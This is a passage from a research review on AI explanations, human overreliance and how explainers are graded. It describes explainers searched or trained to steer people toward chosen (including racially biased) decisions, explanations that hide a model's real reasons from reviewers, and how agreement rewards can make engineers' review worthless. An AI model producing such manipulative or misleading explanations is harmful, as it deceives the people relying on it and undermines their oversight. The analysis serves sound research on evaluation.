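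Marusich and colleagues then split the results by whether the AI was right. People who saw only the prediction followed right advice more often than wrong advice. In the explanation conditions, acceptance of wrong advice rose as much as acceptance of right advice, and in some cases more. The researchers hadn't specified this analysis in advance, but it fits the unchanged accuracy. The model was right about 70% of the time, so even if acceptance of right and wrong advice each rose by ten points, accuracy would rise by only four. The gain would be smaller if acceptance of wrong advice rose more than acceptance of right advice.

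Plausibility had a stronger effect in *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023). The 300 participants rated ten health statements on a scale from certainly false to certainly true, saw an AI's verdict, and rated each statement again. The verdict was wrong for five of them. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw an implausible explanation, which might mention cats when the statement was about humans, or support the opposite conclusion. The last group also saw a plausible explanation. ChatGPT had written arguments for and against each statement, and the researchers showed the one that matched the verdict.

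The paper gives results for each statement. The averages below cover the five statements with wrong advice and the five with right advice separately.

| Explanation | Moved towards wrong advice | Moved towards right advice | Switched sides after wrong advice | Switched sides after right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 60.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Implausible | 58.5% | 60.7% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
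| Plausible | 71.9% | 65.7% | 36.9% | 33.6% |

The last two columns count people who moved from believing a statement, or having no opinion, to disbelieving it, or the reverse. A plausible explanation raised this share by almost the same amount, about 11 points, for right and wrong advice. It also made people 17 points more likely to move towards wrong advice, but only about five points more likely to move towards right advice. Before the advice, the majority was right on three of the five statements that later received a wrong verdict. After a plausible explanation, the majority was wrong on all five. With the verdict alone, the majority stayed right on those three.

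These figures call for caution. Each statement always came with the same verdict, so the two sets of statements may differ in other ways, and Sergeeva and colleagues note that participants had little incentive to be accurate. Still, the experiment separates the effect of an explanation's plausibility from the effect of having an explanation at all, and implausible reasons had about the same effect as no reasons.

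In Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment, plausible explanations increased movement towards wrong advice more than movement towards right advice. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations had a larger effect for right answers. Explanations that are equally persuasive for right and wrong advice could produce both results, because they can win over only people who don't already agree, and more people disagree with some answers than others. Most people doubted the right answers to Kim and colleagues' questions, while Sergeeva and colleagues gave wrong verdicts on several statements that most people had judged correctly. A change in discernment might therefore reflect the choice of questions more than any information in the explanation.

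### When explanations leave acceptance unchanged or lower it

Explanations don't always increase acceptance. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job. A program suggested six changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off. In one version, each suggestion came with a short reason, for example that it would reduce overstaffing. The program based the reason on the part of its scoring that the change improved most, so these explanations were faithful.

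On average, participants accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions when they saw reasons and 4.44 when they didn't. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so the result can't show whether reasons changed how well people told right suggestions from wrong ones.

Eye-tracking glasses did show that, with explanations on screen, the typical participant's share of looking time on the list of suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by hand. That would be welcome if the explanations were enough to judge a suggestion, but otherwise participants were looking less at the evidence that could have exposed a bad one.

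*The Drawback of Insight* (Pias, Akter and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper, reports that explanations lowered some people's agreement with an AI. About 225 participants looked at heavily blurred photographs and rated how far they agreed with the AI's label. Some saw only the label, such as "trophy". Others also saw an empty reason (it is a trophy because it looks like one) or a meaningful one (it has a gold cup and a square white base). People who were less comfortable with technology and people who scored high on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and unstable, agreed more when there was no explanation. For people low in neuroticism, the type of explanation made no difference.

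One label in five was wrong, but Pias and colleagues didn't report results separately for right and wrong labels. The lower agreement could therefore mean that some readers became more careful, or that they rejected good advice. The study does suggest that how persuasive an explanation is depends on who reads it. A response model that predicts only the average reaction would miss people who react in the opposite way.

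### Explanations that are cheap to check

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from studies using mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people who accept wrong advice are often making a reasonable choice, because checking advice takes effort and accepting it takes none. If an explanation takes as long to check as the problem takes to solve, people have little reason to use it. The researchers predicted that explanations would help when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check, and tested this in five studies with 731 people.

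Each maze had four possible exits, and only one was correct. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's own accuracy in earlier trials. Some participants saw only its choice, while others also saw a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong advice. On mazes of 50 by 50, which take a long time to solve by hand, people with the path accepted wrong advice less often. Their overall accuracy also rose, in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, which makes it unlikely that the path had simply made people suspicious of all advice.

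In another study, people saw the path written as directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The directions described the same kind of route as the highlighted path, but people had to trace each step to find the mistake. On both medium and hard mazes, they accepted wrong advice more often with written directions than with the highlighted path. People with written directions did no better than people who had no explanation.

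Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make the mistakes obvious. In one version, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted the wrong exit, but only 15 people saw this version. The design also has little practical use, because an AI that could detect where its path crossed a wall could have looked for another exit instead.

The maze helps the reader because, unusually, no valid path leads to a wrong exit. Even an explainer trained to get its advice accepted would have to draw a path that crosses a wall. It could only make the crossing harder to see, and the written directions show that a change of format can easily do that. Readers in the LSAT and health experiments had no such protection, since a writer can produce a fluent argument for either answer.

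### Conditions under which discernment rises

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) generalises from the maze, arguing that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the reader verify whether the advice is correct. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions can be slow to find but are quick to check, such as colouring a large network with three colours so that no neighbours match.

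Fok supports this with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation allowed readers to check the answer, and in all five, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24, and in those three, people could do as well with just the AI's recommendation and confidence. This pattern depends on the paper's own judgments about which explanations allowed checking, and the outcomes were already known. The standard of success is also demanding, because an explanation can improve discernment without helping people outperform a very accurate AI.

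Whether an explanation lets a reader check an AI's answer depends on its content, not just its format. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can't tell from the highlighted words whether the review is positive, so she has to read all of it, which she hoped to avoid.

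Checking an explanation may also confirm an answer without being able to refute it. If the question is whether any route exists, a path through a wall shows that the AI's route is bad, but the answer could still be yes. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, a path to one of them proves very little. Fok predicts that readers would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit. Finding a flaw in the AI's reason has a similar limit. An AI that bases a lung diagnosis on a mark outside the lung may still be right, and rejecting the diagnosis would then be a mistake. More often, the AI gives a reason that looks good for a diagnosis that is wrong.

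Faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of help. If a person guesses an answer by intuition and later writes a proof, the proof lets others confirm the answer even though it doesn't report how she reached it. A complete list of the numerical weights in a large model would be faithful, but no reader could use it to check a single decision. Fok concludes that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for an isolated decision, but that faithfulness may help people learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses over time. This agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg's point that better decisions are no evidence of faithfulness.

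Readers sometimes have to act on predictions they can't yet check, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime next year. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently, so even with an ideal explanation, some wrong predictions would look the same as right ones. A reader who misjudges the odds can still use explanations to correct her estimate, but she can't use them to identify the exceptions. Many studies of AI explanations have used tasks like this, including predicting reoffending, which may partly account for their disappointing results.

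Even when people can check advice, they need a reason to do it. In another of the maze studies, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. They accepted wrong advice less often when the bonus was higher, and the highlighted path still helped. Most online experiments pay little for accuracy, so they may overstate how readily a professional treating a patient would accept a wrong answer. They may understate it for someone working through hundreds of scans under time pressure, because checking takes time.

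The reader must also know enough to recognise a mistake. Research on group problem-solving, which Fok draws on, similarly found that a member who can't solve a problem will adopt a colleague's correct solution only if she understands enough to see that it is correct. People could recognise mistakes about walls in a maze and contradictory population figures. The book-review participants could probably do so too, since people without help avoided most of the AI's errors. A radiologist may recognise at once that the line on the chest X-ray is a fold of skin, while a patient reading the same explanation may just find the detail precise and convincing.

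## Rewarding agreement

When a faithful explanation points a radiologist to the line on an X-ray that led to an AI's diagnosis, and she recognises the line as a fold of skin and rejects the diagnosis, she avoids a mistake. An explainer trained to maximise agreement gets no reward for that explanation. It would have received the full reward if it had described an imaginary pocket of air and she had accepted the diagnosis. Faithfulness affects the reward only through her decision, and in this case it lowers the reward.

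Accepting wrong advice raises agreement as much as accepting right advice does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice based on several kinds of input, written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If those who didn't correct wrong advice accepted it, the explanations raised agreement by 4.7 percentage points when the advice was right and by 2.3 points when it was wrong. A grade based on accuracy would count the 2.3 points against the explanations.

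### Searching for an explanation that works

Li and Yin used four tasks to test their search for feature scores that lead people to a chosen decision. The tasks were to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic.

The researchers first had to learn how people respond to such scores. They recruited 42 to 80 people per task, and each person made 15 decisions. The scores came from LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for estimating what contributed to a model's prediction. For some participants, the researchers randomly hid or exaggerated some of the scores. The response model, a small neural network, had only 630 to 1,200 decisions per task to learn from.

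To produce a new explanation, the program started with random scores between −1 and 1. It repeatedly adjusted them to raise the response model's predicted probability of the target decision, and stopped when that probability reached about 90% or after 100 steps. Li and Yin ran the search five times for each case and averaged the results. The search penalized scores that didn't add up to the AI's recommendation, but it had no access to the AI.

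### Biased targets and helpful ones

In one experiment, Li and Yin chose targets that would make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, the targets favoured men. In the reoffending task, the target was "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white one. In the biased-text task, the target was "biased" if the text leaned towards the Democrats and "not biased" if it leaned towards the Republicans. In the toxic-text task, it was "toxic" if the victims were white and "not toxic" if they were Black.

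These targets often conflicted with the AI's recommendation. If the AI predicted that a woman earned more than $50,000, the search had to find scores that supported this prediction and still led people to reject it. Presumably it could do so by making the AI's reasons look weak.

Everyone working on the same case saw the same recommendation, so differences between the groups of participants came from the explanations. Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing error rates across groups of cases, such as men and women. They compared how often people wrongly said that someone in each group earned more than $50,000 (a false positive) or wrongly said that they didn't (a false negative).

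Another experiment used targets meant to help. A separate method produced each target by combining people's independent judgments with the AI's recommendation, and these combined answers were generally more accurate than either source alone. The search and the response model stayed the same.

| Task | AI's accuracy | People in the training data | Response model's accuracy | Less fair with biased targets | More accurate with helpful targets |
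|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 78 | 74% | Yes, on false positives | Yes |
| Reoffending | 62% | 80 | 79% | Yes, on false positives | Yes |
| Biased text | 79% | 72 | 65% | Yes, on false negatives | Yes |
| Toxic text | 86% | 42 | 76% | Borderline, on false positives | No clear change |

The biased targets therefore clearly affected only one of the two fairness measures in each of three tasks. The helpful targets raised accuracy in three tasks. In the toxicity task, people's accuracy was already above 80% with the ordinary explanations, which left less room for improvement.

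Participants didn't seem to notice anything odd about the altered explanations, whose scores had started as random numbers. They rated these explanations about as transparent and useful as the LIME and SHAP ones, whether the targets were biased or helpful. The transparency question asked how well the explanations revealed the AI's decision-making process. In the toxicity task, however, participants trusted the AI less with the biased explanations than with LIME. With roughly 45 to 90 people per group, the study could have missed small differences in the other ratings.

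### Better decisions from unfaithful explanations

The helpful explanations were no more faithful than the biased ones. Suppose two AIs both predict that a woman earns less than $50,000, one because she works short hours and the other because she is a woman. The search receives the same information in both cases, so it would produce the same scores, apart from random variation, and we couldn't use them to tell what each AI relied on. And whenever the biased and helpful targets differed for a case, the search looked for different explanations of the same recommendation by the same AI.

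People decided better because the explanations moved them towards targets that were better than their usual decisions. This is close to a real version of Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system, whose random highlights improve decisions. But the benefit lasts only as long as the targets are good, and a reader can't tell from the explanation whether they are.

Simple checks wouldn't expose the problem either, because an explanation can match the AI's predictions without reporting the reasons for them. In three of the four tasks, the sum of the helpful scores tracked the AI's predictions about as closely as SHAP's did, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.89. LIME's correlation was only about 0.4 in the income and reoffending tasks.

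*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that an explanation can match a model's predictions perfectly and still mislead people about the model's reasons. In its example, two features always have the same value, but people consider one a legitimate reason for a decision and the other illegitimate. If the model uses only the illegitimate feature, an explanation that mentions only the legitimate one will still predict every decision correctly, while hiding what people would object to. Real features rarely match exactly, but a postcode, for example, can reveal a lot about someone's race.

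Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested how much this matters to readers. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or commit a crime if released on bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students most often wanted. They showed each of 41 students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and asked if they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

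| What the rules included | Match with the model's predictions | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| None of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Jail and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

If explanations were graded by how often readers agreed to deploy the model, the last explanation would score almost ten times as high as the true rules. Being faithful would lower the score, because readers reject the model's real reasons. The students preferred the misleading version despite a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes. Only about ten people saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a gap between 9% and 88% is hard to explain by chance.

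Six other students could explore several explanations of the same model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. This suggests that an agreement grade is easier to exploit when the explainer alone decides what readers see, though six people are weak evidence.

### Selecting from a set of explanations

An explainer can also steer people by choosing which explanations to show. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) describes X-Selector, a system built for a simulated stock market. Participants started with three million yen and traded one company's shares for 60 virtual days. Each day they entered a provisional order, saw an AI's forecast that the price would rise, fall or stay about the same, and then entered a final order.

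Nine explanations were available each day. Three were heat maps of the price chart, one for each possible forecast, showing which areas counted most towards that forecast. The other six were sentences written by the language model GPT-4V, two supporting each forecast. GPT-4V looked at the chart and argued for the forecast it was told to justify, so its sentences didn't describe how the forecasting AI worked.

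A separate program, trained to make money from the forecasts, calculated the order the participant should place. X-Selector kept this order hidden and used a response model to predict what the participant would order under each of the 512 possible combinations of explanations, including showing none. It then picked the combination predicted to bring the participant's order closest to the program's. On some days it encouraged moderate buying by showing only the heat map for a price rise. When the price was falling steeply, it showed explanations for "stay about the same" as well as "fall", apparently because the response model predicted that people would then sell more.

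Fukuchi and Yamada tested X-Selector in two periods. In one, the AI's forecasts were right 75% of the time. Participants who had X-Selector followed the suggested orders more closely than earlier participants who had seen all nine explanations or only those for the most likely forecast. They also generally ended up with more money. In the other period, the forecasts were right a third of the time, no better than guessing. X-Selector didn't bring orders closer to the suggested ones, and participants who had it made less money than those who had seen all nine explanations.

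The second result counts against the idea that readers will follow whatever explanation scores best. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that participants, who could see the forecasts fail from day to day, judged the AI unreliable and stopped following it. But people who ignored the suggestions didn't do noticeably better than those who followed them. Explanations for all three forecasts may have helped by giving participants several views of the chart, but X-Selector would show all three only if doing so brought people closer to the suggested order. The comparison covers only two periods for one share and 74 people who used X-Selector, so price movements may explain part of the difference.

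A later paper on this approach, *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024), reports that the guidance benefited users who obediently followed it, as one would expect when the suggestions are good. Shu and colleagues criticise X-Selector and Li and Yin's method for steering people to a chosen response without improving their understanding of the task. The improved accuracy in Li and Yin's experiment doesn't contradict this criticism, because nobody tested whether participants could make better decisions on their own afterwards.

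### What the trainer has to learn about readers

The explainer or its trainer needs some knowledge of what readers accept, though it can be very crude. Lakkaraju and Bastani needed to know two features that the students wanted and two that they rejected, and assumed that people trust a model whose explanation includes the wanted features and omits the rejected ones. A response model replaces such a list with predictions learned from past decisions.

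Those predictions don't have to be very accurate. Li and Yin's least accurate response model was right 65% of the time, and the explanations it guided still changed people's decisions. In Fukuchi and Yamada's tests, the correlation between predicted and actual orders was 0.43. When a program chooses among hundreds of explanations for every case, even a modest ability to pick the more effective ones has a substantial effect over many cases.

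These figures can also overstate how well a response model predicts the effect of explanations, because much of what people decide doesn't depend on the explanation. If most people follow the AI's recommendation, a model that always predicts they will can score well without having learned anything about explanations. Similarly, Fukuchi and Yamada's first response model nearly always predicted that people would leave their provisional order unchanged, so they trained it separately to predict whether people would change the order and by how much.

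A response model also has to cover the explanations that the program will try. Otherwise the search may settle on an explanation that works on the response model but has no effect on people. This is a reason to collect reactions to unusual explanations. Li and Yin did so with hidden and exaggerated scores, and Fukuchi and Yamada did so by showing some participants random combinations. Shu and colleagues' response model had the same problem, with a much wider range of possible wordings.

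Language models may not need a response model to influence people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. In the financial cases, they shifted towards a harmful option 28.3% of the time with a neutral agent, 61.4% with a manipulative agent, and 59.6% with a manipulative agent that also had a set of persuasion strategies. The strategies made no visible difference, which suggests that the model could already persuade people without them. The study tested conversations, not explanations of a solver's advice, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

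*When AI Persuades* (2026) treats explanations as a way for an attacker to distort people's trust in an AI's advice, and considers people without expertise in the subject especially vulnerable. A developer who trains an explainer by rewarding agreement could cause much the same distortion without an attacker.

Search and reward training also store knowledge about readers in different places. Li and Yin's search used the response model for every new explanation, so deleting that model would end the steering. Training on a reward changes the explainer's own parameters, so the explainer can then write persuasively without the response model, and nobody has a list of what it learned about readers.

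### Solvers without models of people

Some researchers would prefer powerful AI systems to know as little as possible about what people accept. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for more work on building safe artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's) without human models. A human model is their term for any learned model of human preferences, approval or thinking.

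Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a public transport system for a new city. The engineers test it on invented cities, where its designs look good and come with supporting arguments. If the AI has no model of humans, looking good is decent evidence of being good, because the AI could not aim for the engineers' approval. If it has one, it may have found designs that win approval rather than designs that work. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies for an exam from past papers, so that a higher score is weaker evidence of how well she knows the subject.

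The engineers' review is then less independent of what they are reviewing. Removing the AI's models of humans doesn't solve this completely, since engineers will still reject designs that look bad and adjust the AI until its designs look better. This also favours designs that look good to them but aren't. But Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure within the AI's search, partly because it acts less often.

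They also worry that a programming error can do more damage in a system that knows a lot about people, because the system can infer which mistakes people will overlook. They think a system that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them.

Suppose a developer follows this advice for the solver, but its designs are too complicated for engineers to review unaided, so the developer adds a separate explainer. Training the explainer on agreement would bring the human model back into the system, in the part that the engineers read. The pressure to win approval would also come from the training itself, where a program like Shu and colleagues' compares thousands of explanations, rather than from occasional adjustments by engineers. The explainer could push people towards acceptance without any programming error, because the developer rewarded it for agreement.

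In a hypothetical example, 70% of the solver's designs are good, and engineers who study them without help approve 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. An approved design is then 86% likely to be good. If the explainer raises both approval rates to 95%, an approved design is 70% likely to be good, the same as one that nobody has reviewed. The solver is as free of human models as before, but the engineers' review no longer helps them distinguish good designs from bad ones.

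The separation still helps, because a solver that knows nothing about the engineers can't place a flaw where they are least likely to look, so its flaws remain ordinary mistakes. Engineers can also protect their review by judging the design before they read the explanation, if they can judge it unaided.

The developer would also have to keep the engineers' decisions out of the solver's training. If the solver were rewarded for approved designs, it would learn to produce designs that the explainer could persuade engineers to approve. Discarding versions of the solver whose designs engineers rarely approve would have a similar effect, but more slowly. If one model both solves and explains, training its explanations on agreement stores what it learns about readers in the same parameters that produce the advice.

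Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that human models are hard to avoid, because people want AI to do useful things, and it is difficult to specify a useful task without referring to what people want. This applies even to the transport problem, which is about passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim that their arguments are decisive, but they recommend deciding early whether a design will use human models, because a developer who uses them needs to do it very well.

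An explainer has to learn which words a reader will understand, but not which words will make her agree. A developer could reward it for matching the solver's behaviour, as Cheah and colleagues reward a model for mentioning an inserted phrase exactly when the phrase changed its answer. That would not reward the explainer for learning more about persuasion, although a language model trained on human writing will already have learned a good deal about it.

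## Rewarding correct decisions

Suppose an explainer shows a radiologist the line on an image that led an AI to its diagnosis. She recognises the line as a fold of skin and correctly rejects the diagnosis. If the explainer is graded on the accuracy of her decision, it gets the full reward. It would get the same reward if it had made up a different reason for doubt and she had still rejected the diagnosis.

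### The best policy

Take a task with two options and an explainer that can estimate the chance, c, that the solver's advice is right. If a share a of readers accept the advice, the expected share of correct decisions is:

ca + (1 − c)(1 − a) = (1 − c) + (2c − 1)a

This rises with a when c is above one half and falls when c is below it. The best policy is therefore to argue for the advice as persuasively as possible when it is more likely right than wrong, and against it otherwise. Advice with a 51% chance of being right gets the same one-sided case as advice with a 99% chance.

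Readers who respond fully to such an explainer choose its best guess. The explainer acts as a second solver that gives people its answers in the form of reasons, and it is not rewarded for reporting why the first solver gave its advice. Li and Yin's helpful targets steered people in much the same way, but a separate method chose the answers.

How well the explainer uses its knowledge depends on how often the solver was right during training. Suppose a blurred patch appears in 60% of the scans the solver gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. If p, the share of scans the solver gets right, is 0.9, then in 1,000 scans the patch appears in 90 that the solver gets right and 60 that it gets wrong. The diagnosis is 60% likely to be right even when the patch is present, so the explainer does best to argue for the diagnosis. Training therefore teaches the explainer to ignore the patch, even though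 it appears in most of the scans the solver gets wrong.

Suppose the solver moves to another hospital, where p is 0.4 but the patch is as closely tied to errors as before. Of 1,000 cases, 40 right diagnoses and 360 wrong ones have the patch, so only 10% of diagnoses with the patch are right. The explainer should argue against those diagnoses, but its training ended at the first hospital, and it still argues for every diagnosis.

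| Policy | Accuracy, p = 0.9 | Accuracy, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No explainer | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Argue for all advice | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Argue against advice when the patch appears | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Match acceptance to the chance at p = 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The top row uses the readers from the earlier example, who accept 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. The next two rows assume that readers choose whatever the explanation argues for. An explainer trained at the first hospital learns to argue for all advice because that policy scores 0.90 there. At the second hospital, the same explainer leaves readers much worse off than they would be without it.

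The bottom row shows the effect of the logarithmic reward that Shu and colleagues used. If the reward is 1 plus the logarithm of the share of readers who decide correctly, its expected value is 1 + c ln a + (1 − c) ln(1 − a). This is highest when a, the share of readers who accept the advice, equals c, the probability that the advice is right. In the example, the explainer does best if 60% of readers accept the advice when the patch appears and about 95% accept it when it doesn't. The explainer keeps using the patch, which limits the damage at the second hospital, but readers at the first hospital lose some accuracy.

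### Training on predicted human decisions

Shu and colleagues tested an accuracy grade on people, using hints for spotting AI-written texts. Volunteers judged 2,712 texts, half of them written by AI, with hints from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.1, and their 21,263 decisions trained the response model. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time. They leaned towards answering "human", recognising 61.2% of the human texts but 41.2% of the AI ones.

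In the response model, a frozen copy of the language model Qwen 3.6 turns each text and its hints into a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks each use these numbers to predict the chance that a person will answer "AI", and their predictions are averaged. On new texts, the response model correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions, compared with 60.8% for a version given the texts without the hints, so the response model had learned something about how hints affect people.

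The reward is 1 + ln q, where q is the predicted chance of a correct answer. It has a floor of −5, which matters only when q is below about 0.25%. Shu and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on this reward, using texts that the response model hadn't seen, and compared it with three copies trained in other ways. They then gave each of 693 people hints from one of the four copies and collected 7,455 decisions about 678 further texts.

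| What the training favoured | Accuracy overall | On human texts | On AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, as predicted from human data | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Correct decisions, as predicted from a language model's decisions | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Correct verdicts by the model itself | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints that a language model preferred | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

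These estimates adjust for text difficulty and differences between participants. The overall advantage of training on human decisions is statistically significant against each alternative, and most of it comes from the AI texts. On human texts, only the gap to the preference-trained hints is statistically significant.

The groups ranged from 119 to 230 people, which is a reason for some caution. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce groups this uneven. The odds may have been unequal, which would be harmless, or more people may have left some groups before making a decision, which could bias the comparison.

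Data from real people evidently mattered. When Shu and colleagues replaced the volunteers with a language model, the model was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than the volunteers. It could probably recognise AI writing already, so its decisions were of little use for learning which hints help people who can't.

### Hints that imply a verdict

Shu and colleagues' hints never include a verdict, but their wording can still imply one. In one AI-written post, a supposed student asks for help building a computer processor and mentions that "my scholarship depends on my grades". The explainer trained on human decisions quotes this as an example of "emotionally calibrated appeals", while the preference-trained explainer quotes nearly the same words as an example of "self-deprecating or specific contextual details". A reader of either hint will find the phrase in the post, but the first description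 suggests that AI wrote it and the second suggests that a person did.

Among the original 21,263 decisions, people judging AI texts were right 65.3% of the time when the hints focused on features associated with AI, using words such as "balanced" or "polished", and 37.3% of the time when the hints focused on human features such as typos and awkward phrasing. The researchers call this comparison observational, because the texts that received AI-focused hints may also have been easier to recognise.

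If an explainer is graded on the accuracy of people's decisions, its best policy is to describe a text as polished whenever it seems AI-written and as awkward whenever it seems human. The few sample hints that Shu and colleagues publish fit this pattern. After training on human decisions, the hints mention "grammatical awkwardness" in a human text and "smooth, progressively structured sentences" in an AI one. For both sample AI texts, the hints from the other three explainers mostly describe human qualities such as vulnerability and informality. The paper doesn't report how often the trained hints describe human or AI qualities, so the samples may not be typical.

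An explanation that gives away an answer without helping the reader work it out is an example of label leakage. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) count an explanation as leaking if an observer can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. With a language model as the observer, about 85% of human-written explanations leaked in a set of common-sense questions, as did about 97% in a set of questions about how one sentence relates to another. A good reason for an answer usually points to that answer, so leaking isn't a fault in itself. But an accuracy grade can't separate how much the reason helped the reader from how much the giveaway did.

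An explanation that just states the answer can score much higher than one that gives a real reason. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on a language model that answered true-or-false questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. Relevant facts (he is a person, and people can ride horses) raised the model's accuracy by 13.8 percentage points on average, compared with 40.6 points for stating the answer.

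Hase and colleagues tried to correct for this by measuring how much explanations help, separately for explanations that leak the answer and those that don't, then averaging the two results. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions whether averaging solves the problem when trivial explanations leak the answer. The score is also undefined if every explanation leaks. Jiang and colleagues identify the giveaway words, rewrite them to suit each possible answer, and train an evaluator to ignore whatever changes between the versions. On their measure, relevant facts score 0.115 and bare answers 0.038.

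A developer can also penalise leakage during training. Hase and colleagues rewarded explanations when an observer could predict a model's answer from the question and explanation together, and subtracted a penalty when the explanation alone was enough to predict it. For one model, this reduced the share of leaking explanations from 86% to 75%. But only one of four models improved significantly on the leakage-adjusted score with the more stable of their two training methods.

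The same idea suggests showing Shu and colleagues' hints to people who can't see the texts. If those people guessed the author nearly as well as people who could read the texts, the hints would be working mainly by implying an answer. Shu and colleagues tested a response model that saw only the texts, but not one that saw only the hints.

### Comparing hints with a verdict, or with nothing

The model trained to give correct verdicts judged 85.7% of texts correctly, but people who read its hints were right only 54.6% of the time. Being able to judge accurately is evidently not enough for a model to write hints that people can use. To do best under an accuracy grade, a model needs both a good estimate of the answer and knowledge of what influences readers, and this model had been trained only to estimate the answer.

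A plain verdict from that model might have helped readers as much as the best hints did. If they had followed the verdict in a random 70% of cases and rejected it in the rest, they would have been right about 64% of the time. Shu and colleagues withheld verdicts so that people would judge for themselves instead of anchoring on the AI's conclusion. Independent judgment earns no credit when hints are graded only by the accuracy of people's decisions. A developer who cares only about correct decisions would have to consider showing the verdict, so a developer who objects to showing it must also care about something else.

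Every participant in Shu and colleagues' test saw hints, so we don't know how well people would have done without any. The test therefore can't measure the hints' behavioural value, which *Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Guo and colleagues, defines as the difference between people's average score with an explanation and without it. The trained hints beat the three alternatives by 8 to 13 points, but part of that advantage could come from some of the alternatives lowering people's scores. On AI texts, people scored below 50% with all three, perhaps because those hints described AI writing in human terms.

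The study also didn't measure faithfulness. It's unclear what the hints should be faithful to, because the explainer is asked what the reader should focus on, not how any solver reached a verdict. Researchers could still ask the model for its own verdict, remove the phrases the hints point to, and see whether the verdict changes. If it didn't, the hints would be pointing readers to features the model doesn't rely on.

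No one tested participants without hints afterwards. Such a test could have helped show whether they had learned to look for particular features or just to follow the tone of the hints, since only those who had learned the features would keep some of the benefit once the hints were gone. Accuracy did rise by roughly two percentage points over ten texts, but this could reflect familiarity with the task, or people who were good at it staying longer.

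### Rewarding information that the advice lacks

Another way to use correct answers in training is to replace the response model with an ideal decision-maker. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) starts with a recommendation and a text that may contain information the recommendation doesn't reflect. For instance, a vision model estimates the risk of heart trouble from a chest X-ray, and a radiologist's report mentions an enlarged heart. The system lists findings from the report that should improve the decision.

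The reward compares how well an ideal decision-maker would do with both the recommendation and the findings to how well they would do with the recommendation alone. Findings earn nothing if they aren't in the report or if they add nothing to the recommendation. When no finding would help, the system earns its reward by listing none. The findings come from a fixed list of items that are either present or absent, so a confident tone can't raise the score.

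The explanation is meant to report what the source of the recommendation left out, so it isn't meant to be faithful to that source. The reward does enforce, at least approximately, that the explanation's statements are true. But the reward relies on a language model to determine which findings are present, so it inherits that model's mistakes.

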